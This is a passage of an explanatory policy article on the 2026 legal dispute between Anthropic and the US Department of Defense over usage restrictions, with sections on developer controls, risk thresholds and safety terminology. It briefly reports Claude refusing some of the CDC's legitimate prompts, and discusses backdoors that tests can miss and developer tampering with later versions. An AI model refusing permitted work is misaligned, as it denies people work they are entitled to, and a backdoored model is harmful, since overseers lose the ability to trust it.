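| What data the model learned from | Type, origin and method of selection | Whether the data included technicians' messages and pressure units |
| How often the model misreads a number | Nothing specific | Results for each kind of message; access to run the firm's own tests |
| When the model will change | Nothing specific | 90 days' notice and continued access to the old version |
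| What has gone wrong for other customers | Nothing | Prompt notice of serious errors |
| Every way the model could fail | Nothing specific | Only the failures the developer knows about |

The reply is convincing for the first four rows if the buyer is large enough or the developer wants the business. The Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish template contract terms, which would help small firms most. No contract can supply the item in the last row, because the developer does not have a complete list either.

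Relying less on the model can also change the firm's legal position. If a mechanical relief valve protects the main and the language model only advises on saving electricity, the model would probably no longer count as a safety component.

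## A developer's attempt to limit military use: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A developer can try to prevent dangerous uses of its model by forbidding them in its terms. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after a dispute over two such prohibitions. Anthropic held that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, while the department held that the government should decide how to use the models within the law.

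### From a contract term to two lawsuits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

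In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei did not, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin observed that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

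Anthropic refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
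| 5 March | The department's chief information officer orders the removal of Claude within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the president's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims, including those against the first designation |
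| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Judge Lin concluded that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. The second covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implies deception because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of Congress's account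 of the threats it had in mind.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential.

Anthropic says in its petition that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The court had not yet decided whether to do so, so the second designation remains in force as December begins.

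### The model, the context and the authority to decide

Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon. The table separates that question from the others in the dispute.

| Claim | Made by | Concerns | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude cannot yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably | Anthropic | The model in a particular weapon and setting | Realistic tests of that weapon |
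| Claude might collect more data about Americans than its user intended | Anthropic | The model in a particular surveillance system | Tests on that task |
| Existing law does not address what AI makes possible in surveillance | Anthropic | Authority | Legislation |
| The government decides among lawful uses | The department | Authority | Law and contracts |
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | The department | The context: who can reach the installed copy | Inspecting the installation |
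| Anthropic could tamper with a future version | The department | The model and trust in its developer | Tests before each update, in part |

The first and fourth claims can both be true, since a government may have the authority to use a weapon that does not work well. Legality and reliability overlap, because a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be unlawful to use. But someone still has to measure how often a weapon confuses the two, and Judge Lin's account of the negotiations includes no failure rate for any weapon.

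Anthropic was relying on what Amodei called "our understanding of how these particular models behave". That understanding is evidence, but it cannot show that Claude is unsafe in every weapon. A weapon that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea requires less of a model than one that looks for people in a city. In safety engineering, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the system, so missing evidence counts against deployment. The department was better placed than Anthropic to supply that evidence, because it and its cloud suppliers already test each new version of Claude on prompts that resemble real tasks, without Anthropic's supervision.

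According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. If that was true, the two sides were arguing about who would decide on a future weapon, and had no design to test.

### What a developer can control

A developer has four main ways to limit how customers use its model. Their strength depends on where the model runs.

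| Means | Hosted commercial service | Copy on a classified network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The developer can often detect a breach | The developer cannot see a breach | A licence may forbid a use, but the developer may not know who the users are |
| Technical restrictions | Training and live filters | Mainly training | Training, which users can weaken by fine-tuning |
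| Monitoring | By the developer or host | By the customer | Only by the user |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Only by refusing to supply the next version | Impossible for copies already released |

The department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Judge Lin therefore described the two prohibitions as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. In Europe, excluding a use in this way can change who bears the legal duties, but it does not make misuse easier to detect.

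A developer in this position may have to ask how customers are using its model. The department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but officials still cited the question as a reason for distrust.

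Technical restrictions can block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix this. Exceptions to contractual restrictions can also be hard to get in time. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to request an exception. If a missile were approaching, the department could not count on Anthropic answering soon enough.

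Michael also warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down an installed copy. The department's lawyers then turned to the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a later version. The appeals court took that risk seriously because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

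The concern is technically sound because tests can miss a backdoor, but it applies to every supplier of closed models. The government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also said that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, so accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed the risk.

### Losing a model suddenly

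Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. In this dispute, however, the customer ended the service. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, but some civilian agencies acted within hours, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This work is much easier to do before losing a supplier.

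The effects spread to companies that had built Claude into their products. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and trade associations said their members might have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

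An operator that changes models also loses most of its test evidence. Suppose a military unit can check 50 representative outputs a day from a replacement model, or 9,000 in 180 days. If it finds no serious errors, it can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about one in 3,000. A unit that has to switch overnight starts without this evidence.

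An operator that holds its own copy of the model avoids a sudden shutdown, but the developer then cannot stop a dangerous use. Any arrangement that fully protects a buyer from withdrawal also stops the developer from using withdrawal as an effective safeguard.

### Starr's thresholds for nuclear power

Judging whether a weapon is reliable enough requires defining "enough". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI used in defence must meet risk thresholds like those that already govern other safety-critical systems. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act to reduce it.

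Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found quantitative risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 a year for every million people, which was comparable to the risks people accept in daily life. He proposed a design target of 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the minimum risk from natural hazards. The passage they quote gives this as 0.1 deaths per million, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. In a country of 340 million people, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target about three.

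Engineers turn such limits into requirements for individual protective functions. The table gives the maximum probability of failure for each *safety integrity level* (SIL) that Khlaaf and Myers West list, and the number of failure-free tests needed to support that probability under the rule of three.

| Level | Maximum chance of failing when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | About 30 |
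| SIL 2 | 1% | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Starr's figures do not apply directly to weapons, which people build to cause harm. A military threshold would have to count unintended deaths, such as those of civilians and friendly troops, and specify the conditions in which they might occur. But the method of setting the limit first and then showing that the weapon meets it still works.

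Starr also thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide how much risk is acceptable. This supports the department's view that a supplier should not set military policy, but it does not justify deciding without the measurements. Khlaaf and Myers West expect public deliberation involving legislators and regulators, which one official's memorandum does not provide. Anthropic could still decline to sell for a use it considered unsafe, and Judge Lin noted that the department could choose another supplier.

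### The charge of redefined safety terms

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what it requires. The table gives three of their examples.

| Term | In established practice | In AI development, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming its surroundings | Steering a model towards human intentions, or keeping dangerous abilities from spreading |
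| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a limit already set for a particular use | A source of the target itself, or an argument that a model will not cause "catastrophe" |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Prompting a model until it produces harmful output |

They worry that a military buyer will see a familiar term and assume that the usual evidence supports it. The second example is the most serious, because a developer that sets its own target can choose an easy one and then argue that it has met it. They also criticise the department's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, but tested broad capabilities and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

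Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence shows that the meanings differ, but it is weaker on motive, since researchers can adopt a word from another field without intending to lower its standards. They also say that developers use these terms to speed up military adoption of AI systems, and that these systems give attackers more ways in. The 2026 dispute fits that account poorly in one respect, because the developer wanted tighter limits than the military did.

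### Faster adoption and human performance

The case for moving faster starts from competition with China. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, its supporters believe that rapid, widespread use of AI will preserve America's military advantage. US Vice President JD Vance has said that the AI future will not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In his January memorandum, Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

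Khlaaf and Myers West reply that an unreliable system is a military weakness, and that its promised benefits remain unproven. They are right that speed gives no advantage if the system fails in battle. But waiting can also do harm, for example if a better warning system would have saved a ship's crew in the meantime. Which risk is greater depends on the use, because a mistake in selecting a target may leave no time for correction, unlike a mistake in summarising a supply report.

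Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the department's position, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Safety engineers also value availability, meaning that a system works when someone needs it. A restriction that both sides have agreed to, tested and planned around threatens availability much less than one that a commander discovers during an operation.

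Some advocates of adoption would accept an AI system once it performs as well as an average person. Khlaaf and Myers West rule out this comparison because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They go too far, since Starr's upper limit came from comparing a new risk with risks people already accepted. If people make an identification today, their error rate is useful evidence about whether a machine would do better.

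Matching the analysts' error rate is still not enough. If analysts identify 100 targets a month and get 2% wrong, they make two mistakes. A model that identifies 1,000 targets a month and gets only 1% wrong makes ten. Its mistakes may also be harder to contain, because every unit using the same model could misidentify the same kind of vehicle on the same day.
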